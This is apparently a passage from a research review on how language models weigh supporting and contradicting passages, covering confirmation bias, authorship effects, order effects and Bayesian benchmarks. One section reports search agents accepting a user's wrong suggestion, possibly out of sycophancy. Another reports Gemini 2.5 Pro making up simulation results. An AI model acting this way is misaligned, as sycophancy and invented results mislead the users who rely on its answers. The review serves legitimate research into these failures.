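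## Supporting and contradicting passages together: the evidence for confirmation bias

Most of the experiments so far used prompts with text supporting only one side of the question, but a search engine often returns passages that disagree. Xie and colleagues reported that models reading such a mixture show "a strong confirmation bias". A model that accepted contrary text on its own often went back to its stored answer when another passage supported that answer. Confirmation bias here means giving more weight to passages that agree with the stored answer than to equally good passages that contradict it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a different habit, looking for evidence that fits one's current guess.

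### One passage for each side

For each question, Xie and colleagues put the model's own background paragraph and ChatGPT's contrary passage in the prompt, in random order. On PopQA, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 43.0%, compared with 3.7% when it read only two contrary passages. GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%, compared with 8.9%.

An unbiased reader would also show this rise, which the researchers treat as a sign of confirmation bias. A reader who knew nothing about the subject and trusted both passages equally would never give the model's stored answer after reading only contrary text, but would give it half the time after reading one passage for each side, so the right benchmark is 50%. ChatGPT fell below 50%, so it slightly favoured the passage that contradicted its stored answer in this test. All eight models averaged 54%.

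Xie and colleagues also varied the number of passages on each side. In the table, 1:2 means one passage for the stored answer and two against it. The figures are memorization ratios on PopQA for four of the models:

| Model | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:2 | 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
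| Vicuna-33B | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

The 1:2 and 2:1 conditions are mirror images, which allows a fairer test than the comparison with contrary text alone. When two passages out of three supported ChatGPT's stored answer, it sided with them 86.2% of the time. When two out of three contradicted it, it sided with them 70.0% of the time. An even-handed reader would follow the majority equally often in both cases. Half the difference between the two rates is an index of how far a model leans toward its stored answer:

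index = (M at 1:2 + M at 2:1) / 2 − 50.

For ChatGPT this gives (30.0 + 86.2) / 2 − 50 = +8.1 points. Zero means even-handed, and a negative value means that the model leans toward the contrary answer. The index is this reference's own calculation from the published ratios; Xie and colleagues do not report it. Here it is for all eight models:

| Model | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.7 | +17.4 |
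| Vicuna-33B | +18.6 | +5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | +9.2 | +30.0 |
| ChatGPT | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen-7B | +6.5 | +15.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | +2.1 | +38.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | −2.8 | +14.7 |
| PaLM 2 | −7.2 | +12.2 |

On simple facts, "strong confirmation bias" fairly describes GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B. GPT-4 kept its stored answer half the time even when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. The other models favored their stored answers only slightly, and Llama 2 70B didn't favor them at all. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Vicuna showed more bias than the smaller one, while the larger Llama 2 showed less. The bias also depends on the questions, because the order of the models changes almost completely on StrategyQA. Only GPT-4 has an index above +10 on both sets of questions.

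Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The paper gives PaLM 2 a ratio of 15.8% on PopQA both with no supporting passage and with one, which looks like a copying error, so PaLM 2's −7.2 is unreliable. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" about a quarter of the time in the two conditions behind the index, and PaLM 2 nearly half the time, but the ratio excludes these replies. Vicuna-7B kept 44.9% of its StrategyQA answers even with no supporting passage, so its +38.0 is weak evidence of how it weighs one passage against another.

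The index also assumes that the passages on the two sides were equally persuasive, and one result suggests they were not. Going from 1:1 to 2:2 adds one passage to each side, and equally persuasive passages should roughly cancel out. Yet ChatGPT's ratio rose by 20 points, and the ratios of six of the other seven models also rose. Xie and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias grows with the amount of supporting text.

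Another explanation is that the added passages came from different sources. To give each side more than one passage, the researchers added a Wikipedia passage for the true answer and one written by ChatGPT for the false answer. Before any filtering, six of the eight models got more PopQA questions wrong than right. Whenever a stored answer was wrong, the ChatGPT passage supported it and the Wikipedia passage contradicted it. If models are more likely to accept text written by ChatGPT, the result would look like confirmation bias. Separate ratios for right and wrong stored answers would settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

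### A bare answer against a full passage

The best evidence for the bias comes from a smaller test on ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues cut one of the two passages down to its answer alone and left the other intact:

| Supporting text | Contrary text | Stored answer | Contrary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | Full passage | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| Answer only | Full passage | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| Full passage | Answer only | 79.9% | 18.8% |

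Without its supporting details, the contrary answer lost two-thirds of its share, while the stored answer lost none. The same calculation as before, applied to the last two rows, gives a lean of +12.7 points toward the stored answer. The authorship problem doesn't arise here because ChatGPT wrote both passages.

This result also suggests that coherence and detail matter more when the prompt contains opposing evidence. A contrary answer needed a full passage to compete with another full passage, but in earlier experiments one bare sentence was often enough when nothing in the prompt opposed it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the stored answer needs no details in the prompt because the model's weights already hold them.

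If that is right, the lean isn't necessarily an error. An ideal reasoner would also combine what it already knew with what it read (in the standard model, by adding log-odds), so it would need less new evidence for a conclusion it already had good reason to hold. It is doubtful that ChatGPT had such good reason, since it got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right.

### Popular subjects

Xie and colleagues gave four models one passage supporting their stored answer to each PopQA question and one contradicting it, then sorted the results by the popularity of the question's subject. The memorization ratio rose with popularity, and GPT-4 kept about 80% of its stored answers on the most popular questions. The researchers give the usual explanation, that models see popular subjects more often in training.

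A ratio of 80% is 30 points above the 50% expected of an even-handed model, so GPT-4 favoured its stored answers on famous subjects. But popularity also affected whether the contrary passages were true. The researchers made each one support the correct answer if the stored answer was wrong, and a random false answer if it was right. Since models know more about popular subjects, most contrary passages about them were false, while many about obscure subjects were true.

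Suppose a model ignores its stored answer and picks the true passage 70% of the time. If its stored answers are right on 90% of popular questions, it will give the stored answer on 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of them. If they are right on 20% of obscure questions, it will give the stored answer on 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% of those. The ratio is therefore 28 points higher on popular questions without any confirmation bias. But such a model could reach a ratio of 80% only if it picked the true passage at least 80% of the time.

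Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found a similar popularity effect on PopQA. The models mostly followed text that conflicted with their stored answers when the subject was obscure, but they relied more on those answers as the subject's page views rose from about a hundred to a million. The researchers call this an availability bias, meaning a preference for whatever comes to mind easily. This finding concerns resistance to contrary text, so it doesn't show how a model weighs two opposing passages.

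On two other question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Jin and colleagues separated right stored answers from wrong ones and gave each model three passages that contradicted its answer. ChatGPT held on to its wrong answers more than its right ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it could recognise the truth. Its memorization ratio was 50.7% for wrong answers and 18.1% for right ones on Natural Questions, and 39.4% and 19.6% on TriviaQA. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

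The comparison depends almost entirely on ChatGPT. In 11 of the 14 results for the other seven models, the ratio was lower for wrong answers, usually by a few points. ChatGPT was the hardest model to grade because it gave long replies. Closed-book, it matched the reference answer exactly on only 25.8% of Natural Questions, but its replies contained 59.8% of the words in the reference answers. If some of its "wrong" answers were correct but worded differently, the passages meant to correct them would have agreed with them, and ChatGPT would seem to have kept an incorrect answer. So a preference for true passages remains a possible explanation for part of the popularity effect.

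### Who wrote the passages

In another test, Jin and colleagues gave the models true and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, plus one misleading passage written by ChatGPT for each true one. When a model's stored answer was right, equal numbers of passages supported and contradicted it. Seven of the eight models had memorization ratios between 45% and 51%, close to the 50% expected from a model that favored neither side, while the eighth, ChatGPT, had 69%.

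In another test, the model itself wrote the passage supporting its stored answer. This time the models chose the stored answer more often, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. Jin and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, consistent with the results of Xie and colleagues. But their earlier test, which compared Wikipedia passages supporting the stored answer with opposing machine-written passages, showed no such bias in seven models. Who wrote a passage may matter as much as whether it agrees with the model.

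*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) paired a passage retrieved from Wikipedia with one that a model had written to answer the same question. The two kinds of passage had average lengths within 3% of each other, and the test used only questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer. Given both passages, GPT-4 answered 91.3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset correctly when only the model-written passage led to the right answer. When only the Wikipedia passage did, GPT-4 answered 17.7% correctly, although it had answered all of these questions correctly after reading the Wikipedia passage alone.

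A model might favor a machine-written passage because the passage repeats what the model has stored. To rule this out, the researchers kept only questions on which the closed-book answer, the Wikipedia answer and the machine-written answer all differed. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer from its own passages 67.8% of the time, the Wikipedia answer 12.9% and its closed-book answer 0.9%. Its passages could still reflect a second answer stored in the same weights, but the split was nearly the same, 67.2% to 15.3%, when Llama 2 13B wrote the passages.

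The researchers identified two likely causes of the preference for machine-written passages. These passages share more words with the question than retrieved ones do, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. Machine-written passages are also complete, while retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of about 100 words that may begin or end in the middle of a point. To test the effect of completeness, the researchers had models write longer passages and cut them to the same length, then compared only passages that were about equally similar to the question. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset where the machine-written passage was wrong, GPT-3.5 preferred it to the Wikipedia passage by about 7:1 when it was complete and by just under 3:1 when it was cut. For Llama 2 13B, the preference fell from about 4:1 to 1.6:1. It made little difference whether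 the cut came at the end of a sentence, so the models probably preferred passages that finished a line of thought.

Xie and colleagues found a similar effect on StrategyQA. When they split one side's evidence into separate facts and left the other side's whole, ChatGPT switched to the whole evidence in 38.2% of the cases where it had preferred the side they split. Both results support the idea that coherent text persuades, but here the coherent text was often false and the competing text was a fragment of a true article.

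A preference for machine-written text can't explain every lean in the mixed tests by Xie and colleagues, because models wrote both passages in the 1:1 condition. A preference for the model's own writing might explain those leans, since the researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that models usually favour their own passages more than those by other models. GPT-4 wrote the passage supporting its stored answer, while ChatGPT wrote the one contradicting it. When ChatGPT was tested, it had written both passages, and it showed no lean toward its stored answer in the 1:1 condition.

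### More passages, or the same one again

In tests by Xie and colleagues, adding passages that supported one side nearly always moved the answer toward that side. Jin and colleagues saw the same "majority rule" in Llama 2 7B when they varied the proportion of true to misleading passages. A majority is good evidence if the passages are independent, but ten web pages that copy one press release provide about as much evidence as the press release alone.

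Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models notice the difference. He built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web documents for each. Some are matters of public debate and others involve common misconceptions, so a model may have stored a firm answer to some and have only a leaning on others. In either case, the starting point is whichever of "yes" and "no" the model favours without documents. He then added up to ten documents against that answer. They were either distinct web documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and, where it did, how many documents this took on average:

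| Model | Distinct: changed | Documents needed | Paraphrased: changed | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (a small version) | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

With one or two documents, distinct documents changed more of Llama's answers than paraphrases did, but with larger numbers of documents, paraphrases changed more. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after hearing it several times.

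Repetition may not be the whole explanation. A version of GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were raw extracts from web pages. Three-quarters of the extracts in GroupQA are rated "weak", and one listed as evidence against the diamond industry is just a reference to a journal article. A rewritten document may be clearer, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences results suggest that models would prefer it anyway. A fair test would also have the model rewrite each distinct document once. The higher average number of paraphrases needed is also hard to interpret, because it covers only the questions on which the answer changed. If some answers took many paraphrases to change and never changed with distinct documents, they would raise the average for paraphrases only.

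The models changed their answers much less often, only 10% to 22% of the time, when they read all the documents for a question, which on average were split almost evenly between the two sides. Evenly balanced evidence gives no reason to change, so this stability isn't a sign of confirmation bias. Naphade also started some tests with one document for each side and then added more on one side. With this initial pair, Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer less often, and paraphrases lost most of their advantage over distinct documents. In smaller models, paraphrases sometimes kept that advantage.

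### The order of the passages

For some models, the order of two passages matters far more than which of them agrees with the stored answer. These are the memorization ratios from Xie and colleagues on PopQA, with one passage for each side:

| First passage | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the stored answer | 46.7% | 60.9% | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Contradicts it | 40.1% | 62.7% | 72.2% | 82.8% |

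Llama 2 7B mostly gave the answer from whichever passage it read last. Reversing the order changed its ratio by almost 50 points, while its average over both orders was only 8 points above an even split. PaLM 2 also favoured the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and GPT-4 was hardly affected. With random order, GPT-4's ratio was 61.9% in this experiment and 65.4% in the experiment that varied the number of passages, although the test seems to be the same. A lean of three or four points is therefore weak evidence of a preference.

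Irrelevant passages had less effect on the balance between stored and contrary answers. With one passage for each side plus three irrelevant ones, ChatGPT gave its stored answer 45.6% of the time and the contrary one 48.8%. Llama 2 7B still gave its stored answer about twice as often as the contrary one, but 13.1% of its answers came from the irrelevant text.

Order effects have become smaller in newer models, at least when all the text is in the prompt. Naphade found that early documents have more influence, but the advantage was only 3.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten recent models five short documents about fictional people, three supporting the right answer and two supporting a wrong one. Putting a document that supported the wrong answer first did not detectably increase wrong answers in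 nine of the ten models.

That result doesn't rule out a weaker effect, because some models avoided wrong answers by declining to choose. GPT-5.6 Luna, a fast model from OpenAI, was right 70.5% of the time when a document supporting the right answer came first and 62.5% of the time when a document supporting the wrong answer came first. In almost all other cases, it chose neither answer.

Order mattered much more when the models had to search. Xiao and Yu gave them a search tool whose first page always showed the same three documents, and swapped the positions of the document supporting the right answer and the one supporting the wrong answer. When the document supporting the wrong answer was on top, nine models gave that answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The models had only three tool calls for searching and opening documents, so they could not check everything.

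### A wrong suggestion before the search

Xiao and Yu used the same kind of fictional world to test for confirmation bias. Each of 200 worlds contained three documents for the right answer and three for a wrong one, and the model had eight tool calls to find and read them. In one version, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also named the wrong person, said they believed this was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check.

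The suggestion lowered the accuracy of six models. The table shows by how many percentage points, and how often the model opened at least one document that contradicted the suggestion:

| Model | Accuracy lost | Opened, no suggestion | Opened, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 75.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 58.0% | 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 74.5% | 67.5% |
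| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% | 74.4% |

The researchers detected no effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. They left out Claude Fable 5 because too many of its replies were missing.

The models failed at different stages. The two GPT-5.6 models seldom found the contradicting documents. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its searches, compared with 14% without a suggestion, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so Luna may have found one-sided evidence without preferring it. Qwen3-Next usually found the contradicting documents but often didn't open them. MiniMax opened them but still gave the suggested answer in 45% of those cases, about twice as often as without a suggestion. Only MiniMax's failure resembles the bias that Xie and colleagues described, in which a model sees both sides and favours one.

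The models also may not have been protecting a belief. The names were fictional, so the models had no stored answer, and the hypothesis came from the user. Xiao and Yu note that trust in the user, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), would produce the same results. When the researchers had each model state its own hypothesis before searching, no model became detectably less accurate, and GLM-5 improved by 9.5 points. This favours trust or sycophancy, because if starting with any hypothesis lowered accuracy, the models' own hypotheses should have lowered it too. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, since a model guessing about a fictional person may not name either of the two candidates.

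Telling the affected models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped most of them. Accuracy rose by 40.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.1 for GLM-5, 30.0 for Luna and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax opened more contradicting documents but became 10.5 points less accurate, so getting a model to read contradicting evidence does not guarantee that it will weigh that evidence properly.

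### Changing an answer in a conversation

Another way to exclude stored knowledge is to build a belief within the conversation and then contradict it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) does this with invented words such as "Kitylu". A conversation might establish that things of a certain kind normally have some property and that a particular object is of that kind. The model should then conclude that the object has the property, until a later message names the object as an exception. A program computes the correct answer after every message.

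Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a message supporting that answer with its accuracy after a message defeating it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on two kinds of problem: rules with exceptions, as in the example, and properties that pass from a category to its subcategories. The models were significantly more accurate after supporting messages in 17 of 19 tests. The largest gap was 94 percentage points, for GPT-5.1 on rules with exceptions, where it answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating messages.

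These gaps reflect more than how models weigh evidence, because a model only has to repeat "yes" after a supporting message but has to change its answer after a defeating one. A model that ignored every message and always said "yes" would have the largest possible gap. Several models seem to have done something similar. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the defeating messages as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. This failure to act on evidence they could judge is closer to inertia than to a bias in how they read the text.

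Extended reasoning nearly removed the gap in Qwen3-32B. On rules with exceptions, the gap fell from 67 points when the model answered directly to 1 point when it reasoned at length first. On problems about categories, it fell from 30 points to 7. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers. It had no gap on categories, but its gap on rules with exceptions was as large as that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning.

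## What an ideal reasoner would do with the same evidence

A model that keeps its answer after reading a contradiction may be biased, or it may have had good reason to be confident. Telling these apart takes a standard for how far evidence ought to move a belief. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in log-odds. If a model gives one answer a probability of 80% and its only rival 20%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39. Log-odds of zero mean 50%, and negative values favour the rival. For a stored answer s and a contrary answer c, the rule is

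ln [P(s | passages) / P(c | passages)] = ln [P(s) / P(c)] + Σᵢ ln [P(passageᵢ | s) / P(passageᵢ | c)].

The first term on the right is the prior, the model's belief before it reads anything. Each term in the sum is the weight of one passage, which compares how likely the passage would be if s were true with how likely it would be if c were true. Passages that favor s have positive weights, and passages that favor c have negative weights. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the same rule as a product and states its main condition, that the pieces of evidence must be independent once the true answer is fixed. Copies of a single document don't meet that condition, so their weights can't simply be added.

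### When resistance is rational

A passage that is three times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false has a weight of ln 3 = 1.10. A model that initially assigns 80% probability to its stored answer should lower that to 57% after one such contrary passage and 31% after two. A model that starts at 95% should still be at 68% after two, and change its answer only after a third.

A model can therefore be right to resist contrary claims more when the fact is well known. Suppose a model's stored answers are correct on 90% of popular questions and 20% of obscure ones, and that the contrary answer is correct whenever the stored one is wrong. A contrary passage from a source that is right 80% of the time has a log-odds weight of ln 4 = 1.39. After reading it, the model should be 69% sure of a popular stored answer and 6% sure of an obscure one. It should keep the popular answer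 and give up the obscure one, even though the passages are equally reliable.

A strong prior also favours the stored answer when the passages balance. If a model is 80% confident in that answer and reads one passage for each side, with equal weights, it will still be 80% confident. If it has to pick one answer, it will pick the stored one every time. Its memorization ratio would then be 100%, even with no preference for text that agrees with it, so the 50% benchmark from the previous section doesn't apply to such a model.

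In this framework, a model shows confirmation bias when it gives a passage more weight because the passage agrees with what the model already believes. This isn't always a mistake, because a reader who is unsure whether a source is reliable should trust it less after it claims something almost certainly false.

The additive rule also suggests another reading of the conversation experiment by Jeripity Venkata, in which popularity mattered much more for most models once their earlier answer was in the prompt. The earlier answer may just add a constant to the log-odds of not following the contrary sentence, with popularity counting about as much as before. Percentages can hide this, because the same gap in log-odds covers fewer percentage points near 0 or 100. With the contrary sentence alone, DeepSeek failed to follow it on 2.7% of the least viewed subjects and 6.0% of the most viewed. In the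 conversation, the figures were 35.6% and 56.6%. The gap grew from 3 points to 21, but barely changed in log-odds (0.83 and 0.86). Llama's log-odds gap was 1.94 with the sentence alone and 1.55 in the conversation. Claude's was 2.1 in the conversation, but a gap of that size would barely show in the percentages for the sentence alone, which Claude followed nearly every time. The counts behind some of these figures are very small, and DeepSeek's include many replies that gave neither answer.

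### Fitting the additive model to ChatGPT

The ratios that Xie and colleagues published for mixed passages allow a rough test of the additive rule. The calculation is this reference's own. Let b be the prior, S the weight of a supporting passage and C the weight of a contrary one. Three of ChatGPT's results on PopQA then give three equations:

| Supporting : contrary | Memorization ratio | Log-odds | Additive model |
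|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 43.0% | −0.28 | b + S − C |
| 1:2 | 30.0% | −0.85 | b + S − 2C |
| 2:1 | 86.2% | 1.83 | b + 2S − C |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives C = 0.57, and subtracting the first from the third gives S = 2.11. The prior must then be −1.83, which puts the probability of ChatGPT's stored answer at only 14% before it reads anything.

A prior this low makes little sense. Xie and colleagues chose these questions because ChatGPT gave the stored answer with no passage in the prompt, so the prior should be strongly positive. A well-calibrated prior would be lower than that, but still close to zero on average, because the stored and contrary answers were each right about half the time before filtering.

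The prompt may explain part of this. When the passages disagreed, the instruction was to answer "according to the given information". The prompt included "and your knowledge" only when all the passages agreed. A model that followed the first instruction literally would ignore its prior, but that would make b zero rather than negative.

The negative value probably comes from the assumption that every passage on a side has the same weight. As the previous section explained, the second passage on each side often had a different source from the first. If its weight also differed, then 2.11 and 0.57 apply only to the second passages, and the equations can't separate the prior from the weights of the first passage on each side. The same calculation gives implied priors of 15% for Vicuna-33B, 40% for GPT-4 and 79% for Llama 2 70B. That spread is hard to believe, because all three models had just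 given the stored answer.

ChatGPT's average behaviour does not fit a prior plus a fixed weight for each passage, even if the weights can differ between passages. If a second supporting passage always added 2.11 to the log-odds and a second contrary one always subtracted 0.57, adding both to the 1:1 prompt would give log-odds of 1.27, or a memorization ratio of 78%. The actual ratio was 63.3%. The second contrary passage lowered the log-odds by 1.29 when there were two supporting passages, more than twice as much as when there was one.

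However, averaging over thousands of questions can produce this sort of failure by itself, because the average isn't a belief about any one question. Suppose a model gives its stored answer 99% of the time on one question and 1% of the time on another, for an average of 50%. A supporting passage with a weight of 2 on each question raises the rates to 99.9% and 6.9%. The average rises to only 53%, so the passage appears to have a weight of 0.14. To find out whether a model updates rationally, researchers need its confidence on each question before and after it reads the text.

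### Confidence with and without evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured confidence in both conditions. They took three rules from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats beliefs as probabilities. Evidence for a hypothesis should raise its probability, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and arithmetic problems, and recorded confidence in several ways, including asking the model to state it. These are the results for stated confidence on the science questions:

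| Text before the question | GPT-3.5: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the true answer | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicts with it | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Supporting text plus half as many conflicting sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

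Both models followed the first rule. Conflicting text usually lowered confidence a little, but the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-4o's stated confidence. Irrelevant text should have had no effect, but it lowered confidence too. The drop was smaller when the text came from a completely different field.

The test of the second rule is flawed because it measures confidence in whatever answer the model gives after reading, which may not be its original answer. If conflicting text makes a model switch answers, the model can be very confident in the new answer even if its confidence in the old one changed as Bayes' rule requires. This probably happened in arithmetic, where wrong working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. *BASIL* (2025) avoids this problem by fixing one outcome and asking the model how probable that outcome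 is with and without the evidence. It also asks how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, which makes it possible to apply Bayes' rule to the model's own numbers.

The mixed text is more relevant to confirmation bias. The conflicting sentences had almost no effect once the supporting text was there, even when Kim and colleagues used equal numbers of both. Kim and colleagues suggest that models favor text that matches what they have stored. But they didn't separate questions a model could answer closed-book from those it couldn't, so the original text may have been more useful to the models than sentences written to contradict it.

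### Advice with a stated accuracy

It is hard to say how much weight a passage deserves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoided this problem by replacing passages with advice of known accuracy. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then presented advice from another model, which was fictional, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was hidden. The second prompt also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers measured the model's confidence from its output probabilities, which they had adjusted to match its real accuracy.

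Bayes' rule gives the exact confidence a model should have after receiving advice. Advice that is 70% accurate has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so a model that is 80% sure of its answer should keep that answer but be only 63% sure of it after the adviser disagrees.

When they couldn't see their first answer, the models overreacted to disagreement. The table shows the size of the average change in confidence relative to the ideal one:

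| Model | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the ideal size would take the model from 80% to 37%, so it would switch. Gemma 3 12B even responded to advice described as 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. Given this advice, it switched more than half the time when its initial confidence was below about 77%, although some of those switches would have happened anyway because it was answering the question afresh.

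Part of the asymmetry comes from measuring changes in percentage points. If a model is 80% sure, its confidence can rise by at most 20 points but can fall by 80. If it gave all 70% accurate advice 2.3 times its proper weight in log-odds, the ratio of its change in confidence to an ideal reasoner's would be about 2.6 for opposing advice and 1.6 for supporting advice. The observed ratio for supporting advice was only 1.10, so a real asymmetry probably remains.

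Showing Gemma 3 12B its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 points when there was no advice. Opposing advice changed its answer 39.2% of the time when the first answer was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, where opposing advice changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones.

To find the cause, Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to a different model. The effect disappeared, and the model switched 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They also showed the model an answer it would never have given, a check missing from Jeripity Venkata's conversations. On a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, it abandoned a false "first answer" 74.5% of the time but its real one only 8.8% of the time. So it was not just copying, although it kept a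 plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time. They conclude that models favor consistency with their own earlier choices.

An ideal reasoner would not become more confident from seeing its own answer again, so the models' extra confidence is an error. It differs from confirmation bias because it doesn't require giving more weight to agreeing evidence. These models instead gave too much weight to disagreeing evidence, and the researchers report no confirmation bias under these conditions. They could not rule it out when the first answer was visible, because confidence was then usually above 90% and had little room to rise.

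The result fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models accepted nearly all contrary passages when nothing opposed them, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 leaned toward its stored answers when it read both sides. The prompt in that experiment didn't label either passage as GPT-4's own, so GPT-4 wasn't sticking to a choice it could see. The passages also gave reasons, while a line of advice only names an option. Nobody has yet put two opposing pieces of evidence with known weights in the same prompt and tested whether agreement with the stored answer matters.

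### Predictable changes and explicit reasoning

Another test of bias doesn't require knowing the weight of the evidence. An ideal reasoner can't predict which way its belief will move next, because if it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression:

change in belief = β₁ × initial belief + β₀ + error.

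For an ideal reasoner, the slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs tend to fall further. A second model judged how strongly each answer endorsed a claim before and after extended reasoning or debate. Slopes were positive across many models in forecasting, contested opinions and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. In forecasting, steeper slopes were associated with lower accuracy.

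A positive slope has been called entrenchment, but it can also arise when a model's first estimates are too cautious. If a model assigns 60% probability to claims that are true 90% of the time, good reasoning should predictably raise its estimates. In that case, the first estimates were too low, but the model may have weighed the later evidence correctly.

Recent models can follow Bayes' rule closely when they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, the probabilities needed to interpret each experiment, and up to six results. Without reasoning, five open models did badly, and when their beliefs were used to choose experiments, the final success rate was at least 30 points lower than an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner's success rate.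 On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the simulation results until it could run code, after which it also matched the ideal reasoner.

Those prompts supplied every probability, so the models only had to combine them. A model that reads two web pages has to estimate how likely each page would be to exist if its claim were false. It also needs a prior, which may not be stable. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule they checked. Within one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma. Most studies of knowledge conflict measure the closed-book answer in one prompt and the response to contrary text in another, so the prior they record may not be the one the model starts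 from when it reads the text.

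## Tests with documents that people wrote

A web page has no stated accuracy, and it is often unclear which answer it supports. Researchers and language models write most of the contrary texts used in experiments, and these texts are short, direct and flatly opposed to the model's stored answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much retrieved text differs from such texts. They took 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had already assessed, searched Google and Bing for each, and used software to select the most relevant paragraphs. They also included the fact-checker's own summary. Two people then judged whether each text supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The resulting dataset, DRUID, contains 5,490 claim-text pairs.

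Half of the retrieved texts in DRUID took no clear side or didn't contain enough to settle the claim. The DRUID texts were also longer, contained more hedging and mentioned fewer of the people and places in the claim than texts in two widely used synthetic sets: CounterFact, which is made of single sentences, and ConflictQA, which contains the passages by Xie and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book verdict also contradicted fewer of the texts that supported a claim, 58% in DRUID compared with 97% in CounterFact.

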